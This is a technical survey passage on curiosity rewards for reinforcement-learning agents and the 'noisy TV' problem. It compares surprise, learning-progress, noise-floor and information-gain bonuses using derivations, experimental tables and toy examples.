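Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surprise*, reward surprises that are unlike earlier ones. They keep the prediction error as a list of numbers, one for each part of the prediction, rather than a single size. A memory looks up similar errors from the same episode. An autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, then tries to reconstruct the current error together with what the memory returned, and the bonus is the error in that reconstruction.

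If the agent keeps failing in the same way, the autoencoder learns that pattern and the bonus shrinks. White noise has no pattern, but Le and colleagues argue that the autoencoder can learn to copy it from input to output. This helps only if the autoencoder copies noise better than interesting surprises, because one that copied everything perfectly would give no bonus anywhere.

In a maze where one action showed the agent white noise, adding the memory to RND raised its average task score by around 25%, to 0.9. This was only slightly better than the 0.85 scored by an agent with no curiosity bonus. Plain RND and an ensemble both scored below 0.85. Even with the memory, the agent received its largest bonus for the noisy images, among the states examined.

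The method helped more in some environments without a television. After 50 million frames of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the memory raised RND's score from 2,475 to 5,187. In a grid world with lava, it raised RND's score from 25 to 71, but an agent with no bonus scored 78. Le and colleagues say that without the memory, the bonuses drew agents to the lava because it was hard to predict.

### Rewarding progress

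In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding learning progress to keep agents away from noise, but this can still reward noise if the agent measures progress by comparing a neural network's error on a single observation before and after training on it. Suppose each update moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards what the agent has just seen. The error on that observation falls by a tenth even if the observation is pure static, and the next image of static brings the same reward. In the coin example this reward faded because a Bayesian agent's updates shrink as its data grow, but a network with a fixed learning rate may keep making large updates.

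On Bhaskara and Wang's grid, an agent with this simple reward ended up with a worse world model than an agent that moved at random. They attribute this to the high variance of an estimate based on a single observation. The effect just described probably also contributed, because the agent favored the noisy half of the grid. It spent 32% of its last 5,000 steps among the learnable cells, compared with 43% for random movement.

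Hou and colleagues avoid the problem with two networks, in a method they call Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). A dynamics model $f$ predicts the next observation and updates after every $N$ steps. An error model $g$ looks at the current observation and action and predicts how large the logarithm of the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is the old error that $g$ predicts minus the new error that the agent observes:

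$$r_t=g(o_t,a_t)-\log \mathrm{MSE}\big(o_{t+1},f(o_t,a_t)\big).$$

MSE is the mean squared error. The dynamics model has not yet trained on $o_{t+1}$ when the agent computes this reward, so the agent earns nothing for fitting one particular image of static. Once the old and new models predict static equally badly, positive and negative rewards cancel out. The logarithm makes the reward depend on proportional improvement, so a fall in error from 100 to 50 earns as much as a fall from 10 to 5.

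Hou and colleagues proved that an idealized version of this bonus is at least a constant multiple of the information gain, and that it is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. The inequality guarantees a reward for real learning, but it doesn't rule out a large reward for very little learning. The analysis also assumes that noise is equally strong everywhere, which isn't true of a quiet room with one noisy television.

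In the digit experiment, the bonuses for random and identical pairs stayed close together and fell to zero after about 150 steps. The team then trained agents on the bonus alone in a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 possible states. LPM visited the most states in both noisy conditions, reaching 1,434 when one wall flickered with random pixels and 1,340 when standing idle replaced the view with a random photograph. Without noise, it narrowly lost to a method that rewards observations far from those in the agent's memory.

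LPM led the second-best method by an average of 95 states, which is less than the gap of about 165 states between LPM's own scores with and without the flickering wall. A flickering wall shouldn't help an agent explore, so chance may explain differences of this size.

The next test used a simulated car. The researchers divided its combinations of position and speed into 100 bins and counted how many the agent reached. In the noisy version, an extra control froze the car and returned random numbers. Five runs gave these averages:

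| Bonus | Bins reached without noise | Bins reached with noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60% |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 86% |

The collapse of inverse-dynamics features fits the earlier argument about buttons that cause noise. LPM lost the least, but its lead over the ensemble is uncertain because its score with noise varied by almost 15 percentage points between runs. Part of each drop may also be unrelated to attraction to noise. The extra control freezes the car, so even an agent that used it at random would lose exploring time. The comparison doesn't include an agent with no bonus, which would have shown how large this effect is.

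On Atari games, LPM had the best score in four of six comparisons. In *Space Invaders*, its score fell by 3.9% when idle actions showed random photographs, while the method that scored highest on the normal game dropped to zero. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, LPM reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million.

An agent rewarded for progress may leave too soon if its world model needs many visits before its error begins to fall, because the early visits earn no reward. Using the logarithm of the error creates a different risk, because each halving earns the same reward however small the error is. The agent could keep earning rewards at a blank wall, where an already tiny error might go on shrinking for a long time. The digit experiment showed no sign of this second problem, since the bonus for the identical pairs also fell to zero.

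### Learning the noise floor

*Curiosity-Critic* starts from the goal of rewarding the agent, after each update, for the total fall in the world model's error over every transition visited so far. Computing this reward directly would require testing the model on the whole history at every step.

Bhaskara and Wang found a shortcut. Write $e_t(\theta)$ for the error that a model with parameters $\theta$ makes on the transition visited at step $t$. After the visit at step 5, that transition contributes $e_5(\theta_5)-e_5(\theta_6)$, then $e_5(\theta_6)-e_5(\theta_7)$, and so on. All the middle terms cancel. Without discounting, the total over $T$ steps is therefore

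$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big[e_t(\theta_t)-e_t(\theta_{T+1})\big].$$

One repair is to reward each visit with the world model's current error minus the error that will remain at the end of training. For a fully trained model, that remaining error is the noise floor. This floor isn't known in advance, so a small second network, the critic, learns to predict it. After each update of the world model, the critic trains on the updated model's error on the latest observation. The bonus is the current error minus the critic's prediction.

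In this framework, raw prediction error corresponds to a floor of zero, and the simple version of learning progress corresponds to a floor equal to the error after one update. The floor also includes error that the agent's network can't reduce, even if a better network could. That should help with the agents that kept firing at walls, because their world models failed on events that were predictable in theory.

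These are the results on the grid after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs. The error is the world model's average error on the learnable cells, so lower is better:

| Bonus | Final error | Share of last 5,000 steps in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 43% |
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Simple learning progress | 2.94 | 32% |
| Visit count | 5.59 | 59% |
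| RND on position | 2.22 | 53% |
| RND on the picture | 6.84 | 1% |
| Critic that stores a separate value for each cell | 1.91 | 32% |
| Critic that is a neural network | 1.86 | 71% |
| True noise floor supplied | 1.74 | 95% |

The neural critic had the lowest error of any method that wasn't given the true floor. The world model also learned faster with it, reaching an error below 3 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for RND on position. The critic's estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true floor after 400 steps, long before the world model had learned the other half of the cells.

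The time agents spent among the learnable cells, shown in the last column, only partly explains their error. The agent with a visit-count bonus spent more time there than the random agent, yet its error was more than twice as high. The agent with a separate value for each cell spent only a third of its time there, yet almost matched the neural critic's error. The order in which the agents visited cells, or how evenly they spread their visits, may also matter.

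The noise in this test was also unusually easy to subtract. The best prediction for a black-or-white coin flip is 0.5, which misses by 0.5 either way, so a fully trained model's error is $\sqrt{200}\times0.5\approx7.07$ on every noisy picture. For most noise, the error varies from one picture to the next. Suppose it is 6 half the time and 8 half the time. A perfect critic predicts 7, and the rewards of −1 and +1 should cancel. But Bhaskara and Wang clip negative rewards to zero, so the agent keeps earning an average of 0.5 per visit forever. Noise of this kind would keep producing negative rewards however good the critic's estimate became, although Bhaskara and Wang treat them as temporary results of a bad estimate. An agent that could turn the noise up and down could create such variation itself, if the critic's input didn't show the setting.

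So far the method has been tested only in this grid world, where a random walk already does fairly well. Bhaskara and Wang name Atari games and simulated robots as the next step.

### When the estimate is wrong

A perfect Bayesian agent could calculate how much of its uncertainty is reducible. All of these repairs have to estimate it, or use a stand-in such as novelty. The effect of a mistake is easiest to see in the methods that subtract a noise floor. If $b$ is the true floor and $\hat b$ the estimate, then

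$$\text{error}-\hat b=(\text{error}-b)+(b-\hat b).$$

Learning shrinks the first part. The second part is the estimator's error, which rewards the agent as if there were something to learn. Training therefore strengthens any behavior that leads to places where the noise estimate is too low. This problem largely remains even if the errors average out to zero. Among 100 equally noisy screens whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest estimate is typically about 2.5 standard deviations too low, and the agent gets the most reward from that screen.

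Bhaskara and Wang argue that their method corrects itself. If the critic sets the floor too low, the agent keeps returning to the noise, and each visit gives the critic another example until the false reward disappears. This should work for a fixed set of screens, but less well if the agent can always find or make a new kind of noise, since each new kind needs a new estimate. Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that variance estimates become less reliable in situations unlike the training data, and a curious agent seeks out those situations.

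The opposite mistake may not correct itself. If the critic sets the floor too high for something learnable, the agent gets no reward there and has no reason to return, so the critic gets few new examples to correct its estimate. Agents on the grid moved randomly 30% of the time, so they would sometimes have returned by accident. In a large environment, an agent could mistake a whole region for noise and never go back.

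## Does rewarding information gain instead of surprise remove the problem?

An ideal Bayesian agent doesn't have to estimate its information gain, so any fault in its behavior comes from the reward itself.

### The most an agent can learn about a fixed unknown

Suppose the agent faces an unknown $\theta$ that never changes, such as which of several possible worlds it is in. Write $H(\theta\mid h_t)$ for the entropy of its beliefs after the history $h_t$. Splitting the logarithm turns the information gain from the next observation into two sums:

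$$r_{t+1}=\sum_\theta p(\theta\mid h_{t+1})\log p(\theta\mid h_{t+1})-\sum_\theta p(\theta\mid h_{t+1})\log p(\theta\mid h_t).$$

Now average over the observations the agent might get, using its own probabilities for them. The first sum becomes minus the expected entropy of the new beliefs. In the second sum the logarithm doesn't depend on the observation, and a Bayesian agent's new beliefs average out to its old ones. (If the agent expected to become more confident of something, it should be more confident already.) This gives

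$$\mathbb{E}[r_{t+1}\mid h_t]=H(\theta\mid h_t)-\mathbb{E}\big[H(\theta\mid h_{t+1})\mid h_t\big].$$

The agent's choice of action doesn't disturb the argument, because the agent chooses on the basis of its history and so learns nothing about $\theta$ from the choice itself. When the expected gains from $T$ steps are added up, each intermediate entropy appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

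$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]=H(\theta)-\mathbb{E}\big[H(\theta\mid h_T)\big]=I(\theta;h_T)\le H(\theta).$$

The total expected information gain is the mutual information between the unknown and the history. It can't exceed the prior entropy, because the entropy that remains at the end can't be negative. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) defines an information-seeking agent's goal as this mutual information.

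With eight equally likely worlds, the prior entropy is $\log_2 8=3$ bits, so the agent can expect to gain at most 3 bits of information over its whole life, whatever it does. By contrast, a surprise-rewarded agent watching the television with 30 channels received 4.9 bits at every step.

The limit applies to averages, and a single run can exceed it. Suppose an agent gives world A a probability of 90% and world B 10%, so its prior entropy is 0.47 bits. It then makes an observation that has a 10% chance in A and a 90% chance in B, which moves it to 50–50. The agent earns 0.74 bits for this, more than its whole prior entropy, although it is now less certain than before. But it expected to see this observation only 18% of the time, and the expected gain from looking was 0.21 bits. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) instead rewards the drop in entropy, which has the same average but would give the agent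 −0.53 bits for this observation.

### Two knowledge-seeking agents

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, gives simpler ones a higher prior probability, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) objected that AIXI depends on a teacher to define its rewards, and proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely.

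One version of this agent maximizes the entropy of its future observations under its own predictions, which makes it a surprise-rewarded agent with a perfect Bayesian world model. Leike and Hutter (2015) call it the entropy-seeking agent in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*.

In a deterministic world, the entropy-seeking agent does seek knowledge. Each hypothesis predicts every observation with certainty, so the agent is surprised only because it doesn't know which hypothesis is true. Suppose eight deterministic worlds are equally likely and an observation fits two of them. The agent gave that observation a probability of 1/4, so its surprise is 2 bits. Its belief in each surviving world rises from 1/8 to 1/2, so its information gain is also 2 bits. Leike (2016) notes in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that rewards for surprise and for information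 gain coincide whenever all the hypotheses are deterministic. In a random world the two rewards differ, and noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent from finding out which world it is in.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, therefore rewarded information gain. Write $w_\nu$ for the agent's belief in hypothesis $\nu$, and $\xi$ for its overall prediction, the average of all the hypotheses' predictions weighted by those beliefs. The expected gain is

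$$\sum_\nu w_\nu\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\nu\,\|\,\xi).$$

If every hypothesis assigns the same probabilities to a television's channels, then $\nu$ and $\xi$ make the same predictions about it, and the agent never gets any reward for watching. If the hypotheses disagree about the probabilities, the agent watches only until it has learned them.

The theorems about the two agents differ in scope. Orseau's guarantee for the entropy-seeking agent covers deterministic computable environments and certain rules for how far ahead the agent plans. Under these conditions, the value of the agent's policy converges to the best achievable value. This value is measured by the agent's own reward, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent will succeed at any other task. Orseau and colleagues proved that the information-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take, for any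 countable set of hypotheses, including hypotheses under which outcomes are random. AIXI lacks this guarantee. Leike and Hutter explain that it learns the value of its own policy but generally not what would have happened if it had acted differently.

Orseau and colleagues also showed that the information-seeking agent avoids inescapable traps, where it would have nothing more to learn. For a similar reason, it has no incentive to use a delusion box, a device that lets an agent choose its own observations.

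The entropy-seeking agent can fail even without noise if its probabilities don't add up to 1. This happens with the standard prior over computer programs, because some programs stop producing output. Leike and Hutter give an example with two equally likely worlds. Action α produces an observation with a probability of 0.1, and otherwise the world ends. The observation is 0 in one world and 1 in the other, so the agent learns which world it is in. Action β produces a 0 with a probability of 0.5 in both worlds, so it can't help the agent tell them apart. The entropy formula gives α a score of $-2\times0.05\log_2 0.05\approx0.43$ and β a score of $-0.5\log_2 0.5=0.5$, so the agent picks β. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 corrects the ranking by giving α a score of 1 bit and β a score of 0.

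A reward-seeking agent can also use information gain as a trigger for exploring. BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore designed, calculates at each point how much information it could gain by exploring. If that amount exceeds a threshold, which shrinks over time, it follows the information-seeking policy for a while. Otherwise it pursues reward. Leike and Hutter report that BayesExp's shortfall in value, averaged over time, falls to zero in every computable environment, provided the agent's planning horizon doesn't grow too quickly.

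### The agents in a maze

Orseau and colleagues tried their agent in several toy environments and found that it behaved as expected. Aslanides then built working approximations of all these agents and compared them in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward on 75% of the steps an agent spent there. The agents planned six steps ahead and had 200 steps in total.

Aslanides tested two entropy-seeking agents. For an observation $e$, one was rewarded with the usual surprise, $-\log\xi(e)$, and the other with $-\xi(e)$. When Aslanides put a source of random observations next to the starting tile, both agents stayed with it and stopped exploring. The information-seeking agent explored normally.

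The maze without this extra noise was a less artificial test, because the dispenser was itself random. Aslanides gave the agents two different sets of hypotheses. In one, the agent knew the layout of the maze and that it contained one dispenser, so the only unknown was the dispenser's position. In the other, the agent knew neither and held separate beliefs about every tile. The table shows the average share of reachable tiles visited over 50 runs, with standard deviations:

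| Reward | Only the position unknown | Every tile unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 77.2% ± 20.6 | 98.8% ± 0.9 |
| $-\xi(e)$ | 66.2% ± 27.4 | 86.9% ± 7.8 |
| $-\log\xi(e)$ | 65.9% ± 29.6 | 72.7% ± 10.0 |

The middle column illustrates the entropy limit. The dispenser could be on any of at most 100 tiles, so there are at most $\log_2 100\approx6.6$ bits to learn. After the first payout, the information-seeking agent knows the position and no action brings it further reward, so it wanders at random. The entropy-seeking agents stay on the dispenser, whose payouts keep supplying 0.81 bits of surprise per step. Part of the information-seeking agent's lead in this column therefore comes from its random wandering, as Aslanides points out.

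The last column is better evidence that information gain drives exploration, because the results there no longer depend only on finding the dispenser. The two entropy-seeking agents probably differ in that column because their planning algorithm handles a reward with no upper limit poorly.

The dispenser supplied both the noise and the task reward, so the entropy-seeking agents collected more task reward than an agent trying to maximize it. Aslanides couldn't explain why the reward-maximizing agent did so badly. As in *Bank Heist*, a high score didn't show that an agent was ignoring the noise.

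### An alarm that may never ring

The theorem about untaken actions starts from the situation the agent has reached, so it doesn't cover opportunities the agent has already lost. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) studied whether the best policy under each reward gives up evidence it could have had.

In their main example, a machine has an alarm that will either ring once, at a time the agent doesn't know in advance, or never ring. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice to inspect the machine or play. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the machine's display then stays blank. If it plays, it doesn't learn this at startup, but the display stays active. After that, display steps alternate with alarm steps. On a display step, the agent's button sets the digit shown and a fair coin sets its color.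 On an alarm step, the agent observes whether the alarm is ringing, whichever choice it made at startup. The agent already knows exactly how the display works, so it can't learn anything from it.

To compare policies, Viteri and colleagues ask whether the evidence from one can stand in for the evidence from another. A decoder takes a history collected by one policy and turns it into an imitation of the other policy's history. It may use random numbers, but nobody tells it which world is real. For a source of evidence $E$ and a target $T$, the error is

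$$\delta(E,T)=\inf_G\,\sup_Q\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(GE(Q),\,T(Q)\big).$$

Here $G$ is the decoder, $Q$ is the world, and $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the imitated and real histories give to any event. The formula gives the best decoder's error in the world where that decoder does worst. One policy is at least as good as another if, for a target history of any fixed length, letting the first policy collect evidence for long enough makes this error as small as you like. If the second policy is not also at least as good as the first, the first strictly dominates it.

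Inspecting strictly dominates playing because a decoder can turn an inspecting agent's history into a playing agent's, but can't reliably do the reverse. To produce the playing agent's history, it copies the alarm signals and generates the display's digits and colors from their known rule. To produce the inspecting agent's history, it has to supply the result of the inspection. A thousand silent steps fit both a world with no alarm and a world where the alarm rings later, so the decoder must treat the two alike and will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. For an agent that inspects with probability $s$, the error is $(1-s)/2$ no matter how long it waits.

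Several common rewards nevertheless favor the display:

- A bonus for rarely seen symbols leads every optimal policy to play, if the agent adds up its rewards over 64 or more steps.
- Surprise does so at every discount factor below 1. Each choice brings 2 bits at startup, because inspecting yields an even-odds answer plus a random color, while playing yields one of four equally likely symbols. After that, the random color brings the playing agent 1 bit on every display step, and the inspecting agent gets nothing on those steps.
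- Empowerment rewards an agent for being able to influence what it will observe. The active display lets the agent choose a digit, which is worth 1 bit on every display step.

Viteri and colleagues found similar faults in three other rewards, testing each in its own small environment. For example, a reward for spreading time evenly over states sent the agent to a random state where it learned nothing, and kept it there. They also constructed a case in which a policy that maximizes compression progress misses available evidence, but this requires the designer to fix the description language before choosing the set of possible worlds. It is still unknown whether the same can happen to a compressor that knows that set.

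Information gain favors inspecting. Viteri and colleagues give even odds that the alarm ever rings, and if it does, each successive alarm step is half as likely as the one before. The prior entropy is then exactly 2 bits, half of it about whether the alarm rings and half about when. The expected gains up to each point, in bits, are:

| Point reached | Agent that inspects | Agent that plays |
|---|---|---|
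| Startup | 1 | 0 |
| 1 alarm step | 1.5 | 0.81 |
| 2 alarm steps | 1.75 | 1.30 |
| 3 alarm steps | 1.875 | 1.59 |
| 10 alarm steps | 1.999 | 1.993 |

The inspecting agent is always ahead, so an agent rewarded for information gain chooses to inspect at every finite horizon and every discount factor below 1. But both columns approach 2, so if the reward is the undiscounted total over an infinite life, the two choices tie and the agent has no reason to inspect.

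How serious this tie is depends on the standard. Viteri and colleagues count playing as worse because it fails in some possible world, however improbable. After ten steps without the alarm ringing, the playing agent assigns a probability of about 0.1% to it ringing later. The difference would hardly matter to someone who trusts the prior, but it would matter to someone who needs a guarantee for every possible delay.

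### Paying for each change of belief

Not every reward for changing beliefs has the same limit as information gain. Viteri and colleagues compared four such rewards on two policies, in a world of four independent fair bits with 16 equally likely states. One policy reveals all four bits at once. The other reveals three bits one after another and never reveals the fourth.

The absolute-change reward adds up how far each probability moves, $\sum_\theta|p(\theta)-q(\theta)|$, where $q$ is the old belief and $p$ the new one. When the agent sees all four bits, the true world's probability rises from 1/16 to 1, a change of 15/16. The other fifteen each fall from 1/16 to 0, which together adds another 15/16, for a total of 1.875.

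For the agent that sees one bit at a time, the first bit lowers the probability of eight worlds from 1/16 to 0 and raises that of the other eight from 1/16 to 1/8, so the total change is $16\times\tfrac1{16}=1$. The second bit changes the probabilities of eight worlds by 1/8 each, and the third changes those of four worlds by 1/4 each, so each of these bits also adds 1. The total is 3, so this reward is higher for the policy that learns less.

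The same calculation for all four rewards gives:

| Reward for each update | All four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Squared change (Brier), $\sum(p-q)^2$ | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger, $\sum(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2$ | 1.5 | 1.76 |
| Absolute change, $\sum\lvert p-q\rvert$ | 1.875 | 3 |

Information gain and squared change rank the policies correctly because their expected totals depend only on the agent's initial and final beliefs. The total is the expected fall in entropy for information gain and the expected rise in $\sum_\theta p(\theta)^2$ for squared change. The absolute-change reward also depends on the beliefs in between. The agent can never earn more than 2 from a single update, so it earns more by spreading the same information over several updates.

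An agent can take splitting much further. Suppose two worlds are equally likely, and looking directly at the answer would earn an absolute-change reward of 1. The agent could instead collect weak evidence, each piece equally likely to move its belief up or down by 0.05, until it reaches certainty. This takes 100 steps on average and earns 0.1 per step, for a total of 10 from the same single bit. With steps of 0.005, the total would be 100. Prior entropy therefore doesn't limit this reward. Rewarding an agent for how much its world model's parameters move would probably create a similar problem, because the agent would earn more when the parameters took a less direct path to the same values.

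### When information gain ranks policies correctly

Viteri and colleagues proved that a policy yields more total information gain than any policy it strictly dominates. The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, that every world has a positive prior probability, and that the agent does not discount future rewards. The theorem also covers the squared-change reward and any other reward whose expected total is the change in a continuous, strictly convex function of the agent's beliefs.

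Information gain is an average over worlds, but the comparison of policies uses the worst world, so the proof has to relate the two. This is easy with finitely many worlds. If every world has probability at least $a > 0$ and the average error is $\varepsilon$, the error in any one world is at most $\varepsilon/a$. With eight equally likely worlds, for example, an average error of 1% means an error of at most 8% in any of them. The alarm example has no such minimum probability. An alarm on the twenty-first alarm step has a prior probability of about one in four million, so a decoder can fail completely in that world while barely changing the average.

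An infinite set of possible worlds doesn't always cause this problem. The set of alarm worlds leaves out its limiting case, a world in which inspection announces an alarm that never comes. The later the alarm, the more closely a world resembles this one. Viteri and colleagues proved that if the set contains all such limiting cases, every world has positive probability, and the prior entropy is finite, then total information gain again rewards every strict improvement. Adding the missing world would give the agent a lasting reason to inspect, because by watching alone it could never distinguish a world where inspection falsely announces an alarm from one where inspection correctly reports that there is none.

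Sometimes no policy can collect all the evidence. In another example, the agent can read either of two unknown bits, but reading one destroys the other. In this case, a reward can only express a preference between the bits.

Viteri and colleagues constructed a score that penalizes the decoder's errors directly and works for any set of worlds, but there is no general method for calculating it. They tested a simplified version on 22 sets of four or eight worlds, where the agent planned three steps of interaction and then had to reproduce evidence from four. The new score gave a lower worst-case error than the squared-change reward in 18 sets, the same error in two and a higher error in two. However, they chose this comparison after looking at the cases, and in an earlier benchmark the new score never did better than the squared-change reward. There is little reason yet to give up the simpler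 rewards for small, known sets of worlds.

### Discounting, endless unknowns and imperfect beliefs

Discounting helps in the alarm example by breaking the tie in favor of the earlier answer, but elsewhere it can make an agent accept less information. With a discount factor of 0.99, 3 bits that arrive in 120 steps are worth only 0.9 bits now. If the agent has to choose between those 3 bits and 1 bit immediately, it takes the 1 bit.

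The entropy limit gives no finite bound if the prior's entropy is infinite. AIXI's prior has infinite entropy because it spreads belief so thinly over ever more complex environments. Leike notes that the information-seeking agent's expected total information gain over an infinite life is guaranteed to be finite only if the agent discounts future gains or its prior has finite entropy. An agent with an infinite total need not get stuck, though. For example, a coin's bias can take infinitely many values, but the total information about it grows by only about 1.7 bits for every tenfold increase in flips, so the agent soon learns more by exploring something else.

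A finite limit can also be too high to be useful. Suppose a television plays a prerecorded tape of static with a million black or white pixels in total. If the agent models each pixel as produced by chance when it appears, watching the tape gives no reward. If it instead treats each possible tape as a separate hypothesis, the tape contains a million bits of information about a fixed unknown, and the agent watches to the end. The static is the same in both cases, so an information reward screens out noise only if the designer already treated it as noise when choosing the agent's hypotheses.

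Real agents also have to approximate their beliefs. Leike and Hutter proved that a program can come as close as you like to the ideal knowledge-seeking policy if it runs long enough, but nobody can tell in general when it has. Practical methods such as VIME use cruder beliefs, and the proof of the entropy limit doesn't apply to beliefs that don't follow Bayes' rule.

For example, an agent might estimate a fixed quantity from noisy readings with a variance of 1. Its belief is a bell curve whose variance is stuck at 0.1, and each reading moves the center a tenth of the way towards it. The center never settles, so the agent keeps collecting about 0.076 bits of reward per reading, or about 76 bits after 1,000 readings. An exact Bayesian agent that started from the same belief would expect 3.3 bits from the same 1,000 readings, and the extra reward comes entirely from noise in the readings.

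Even an agent that updates its beliefs exactly can be rewarded for watching noise if all its hypotheses are false. Aslanides says the only strong assumption in the setup is that the true environment is among the hypotheses. Suppose the agent believes that a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time and considers the two equally likely, but the coin is actually fair. The agent expects to earn at most 1 bit in total. But heads and tails push its beliefs in opposite directions equally often, so it repeatedly grows confident in one hypothesis and then swings back towards the other, earning a reward with each swing. After 10,000 flips it will have earned more than 20 bits on average, and the total keeps growing roughly with the square root of the number of flips. The flips of a fair coin are pure noise, so the coin is a noisy TV for this agent, even though the agent is rewarded only for information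 gain and follows Bayes' rule perfectly.

The proof also requires the unknown to stay fixed and the agent to remember what it has learned. If the agent can renew the unknown or forget, it can earn the same reward again.

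## Can an agent keep making new unknowns for itself to discover?

A die is the simplest unknown that an agent can renew. Belikov's figure of $\ln 6$ nats per throw applies to an agent rewarded for learning the current state of the world. Before looking, the agent gives each face a probability of 1/6. After looking, it gives one face a probability of 1, which earns it $\ln 6\approx1.79$ nats. The next throw returns each face's probability to 1/6. The agent makes no mistake, since its model of the die is right, its beliefs follow Bayes' rule, and it does learn which face is up.

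### Dice, decks and bent coins

For a changing state, the sum behind the entropy limit needs another term. Let $U_t$ be the expected entropy of the agent's beliefs about the state just before its $t$-th look, and $V_t$ the expected entropy just after. The world then changes, which adds uncertainty $N_t=U_{t+1}-V_t$. The expected information gain from $T$ looks is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(U_t-V_t)=U_1-V_T+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}N_t.$$

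The first two terms stay within the old limit, but the last can grow without bound. After 1,000 throws of the die, the agent has collected 1,792 nats, and only the first 1.79 came from its initial ignorance. Treating all $T$ throws as one unknown fixed in advance doesn't cap the total, because the limit is then that unknown's entropy, $T\ln 6$, which rises with every throw.

A deck of cards can provide more information. It has about $8\times10^{67}$ possible orders, so an agent gains 225.6 bits by looking through a perfectly mixed deck. A single riffle of a deck in known order adds less uncertainty. In the standard mathematical model of a riffle, 52 fair coin flips decide which half supplies each successive card. Almost every set of flips gives a different order, so the riffle adds very nearly 52 bits of uncertainty. The agent can gain those bits by looking through the deck, then riffle it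 again to create more.

Information gain still differs from surprise if the agent sees the state imperfectly. Suppose a camera reads the die correctly nine times in ten and otherwise reports one of the five wrong faces at random. The readings are as unpredictable as before, so an agent rewarded for surprise still earns 1.79 nats per throw. An agent rewarded for information about the state earns only 1.31, because the camera's errors carry no information about the die. This agent could earn more by cleaning the lens, but it still has the same reason to keep throwing the die.

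The agent also needs something outside itself to produce the secret. If it picks a random number and remembers it, it has nothing to find out later. In this respect information gain is safer than empowerment, which rewards an agent for being able to influence its future observations. Belikov describes an empowerment-seeking robot with a notebook. If the robot writes $k$ symbols chosen uniformly at random from an alphabet of $K$, anyone can later recover its actions from the page, so it receives a reward of $k\log K$. The robot may therefore learn to fill the notebook with random symbols. An agent rewarded for information gain would get no reward for reading its own notes unless it had forgotten them.

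A designer could reward only information about rules, so that rolling a fair die, whose rule is already known, would earn nothing. But some agents can also create new rules to learn. An agent that knows nothing about a bent coin's bias expects to learn 0.28 bits about it from the first flip and 0.20 from the second. If bending new coins took no time or effort, the agent would do best to flip each coin once and then bend another. The designer can treat the biases of all future coins as one large fixed unknown, but the entropy of that unknown grows with the number of coins the agent can make.

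Belikov thinks the agent's design probably can't solve this problem, and proposes changing the environment instead. Every action would use energy, which food would restore, and low energy would make movements weaker and noisier. An agent that stayed with its toy would eventually lose control of its body, so it would have to alternate between playing and foraging. For now this is a plan for experiments, and the argument behind it concerns empowerment, which noise reduces. An agent rewarded for learning the current state could instead earn more by staying hungry. When it observes the state perfectly, its expected reward is the entropy of its prediction, and noisy movements raise that entropy. A battery that ran out without making movements noisier would avoid this fault, but the agent could still spend all its time between charges on the die.

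### New digits from a known rule

An agent can collect information forever without any randomness in the world's rules. Take a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and at each step double it and drop the whole-number part:

$$x\mapsto 2x \bmod 1.$$

Mathematicians call this the doubling map. Starting from 0.7, it gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and so on. Suppose the agent knows the rule exactly but at each step sees only a 1 if $x$ is at least one half and a 0 otherwise. It sees 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the first five binary digits of 0.7. Doubling a binary number moves every digit one place left, and dropping the whole-number part removes the digit that crossed the binary point, so at each step the agent sees the next binary digit of the starting number.

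If every starting point is equally likely, each new digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the earlier digits were, so the agent gains 1 bit about the starting point at every step. The starting point never changes and the world is deterministic, so neither of the usual explanations for endless reward applies. The starting point has infinitely many digits the agent doesn't know, so the prior's entropy is infinite and doesn't limit the total information gain.

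The doubling map keeps the reward at 1 bit per step because it is chaotic. It magnifies small differences, which brings digits too fine for the agent's sensor up to where the sensor can read them. Infinite entropy alone would not be enough. A rule that adds a known irrational number to $x$ each time and drops the whole-number part also has infinitely many possible starting points. But after $T$ looks at the first digit, the possible results divide those starting points into at most $2T$ intervals, so the total gain is at most $\log_2 2T$. After 1,000 looks, this is at most 11 bits, compared with 1,000 bits from the doubling map.

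Belikov points out that a noise-free continuous quantity can carry unlimited information, and suggests adding noise to actions or observations to keep the amount finite. In this case, noise would slow the agent's information gain but not stop it. With a sensor that misreads one digit in ten, the agent would still gain 0.53 bits per step. A computer simulation does limit the total, because standard double-precision arithmetic keeps about 53 binary digits. A typical simulated starting point runs out of digits after about 53 steps, and $x$ stays at zero from then on. A robot with a real chaotic toy, such as a pendulum hanging from another pendulum, would not have this limit, and it could always set the toy swinging again.

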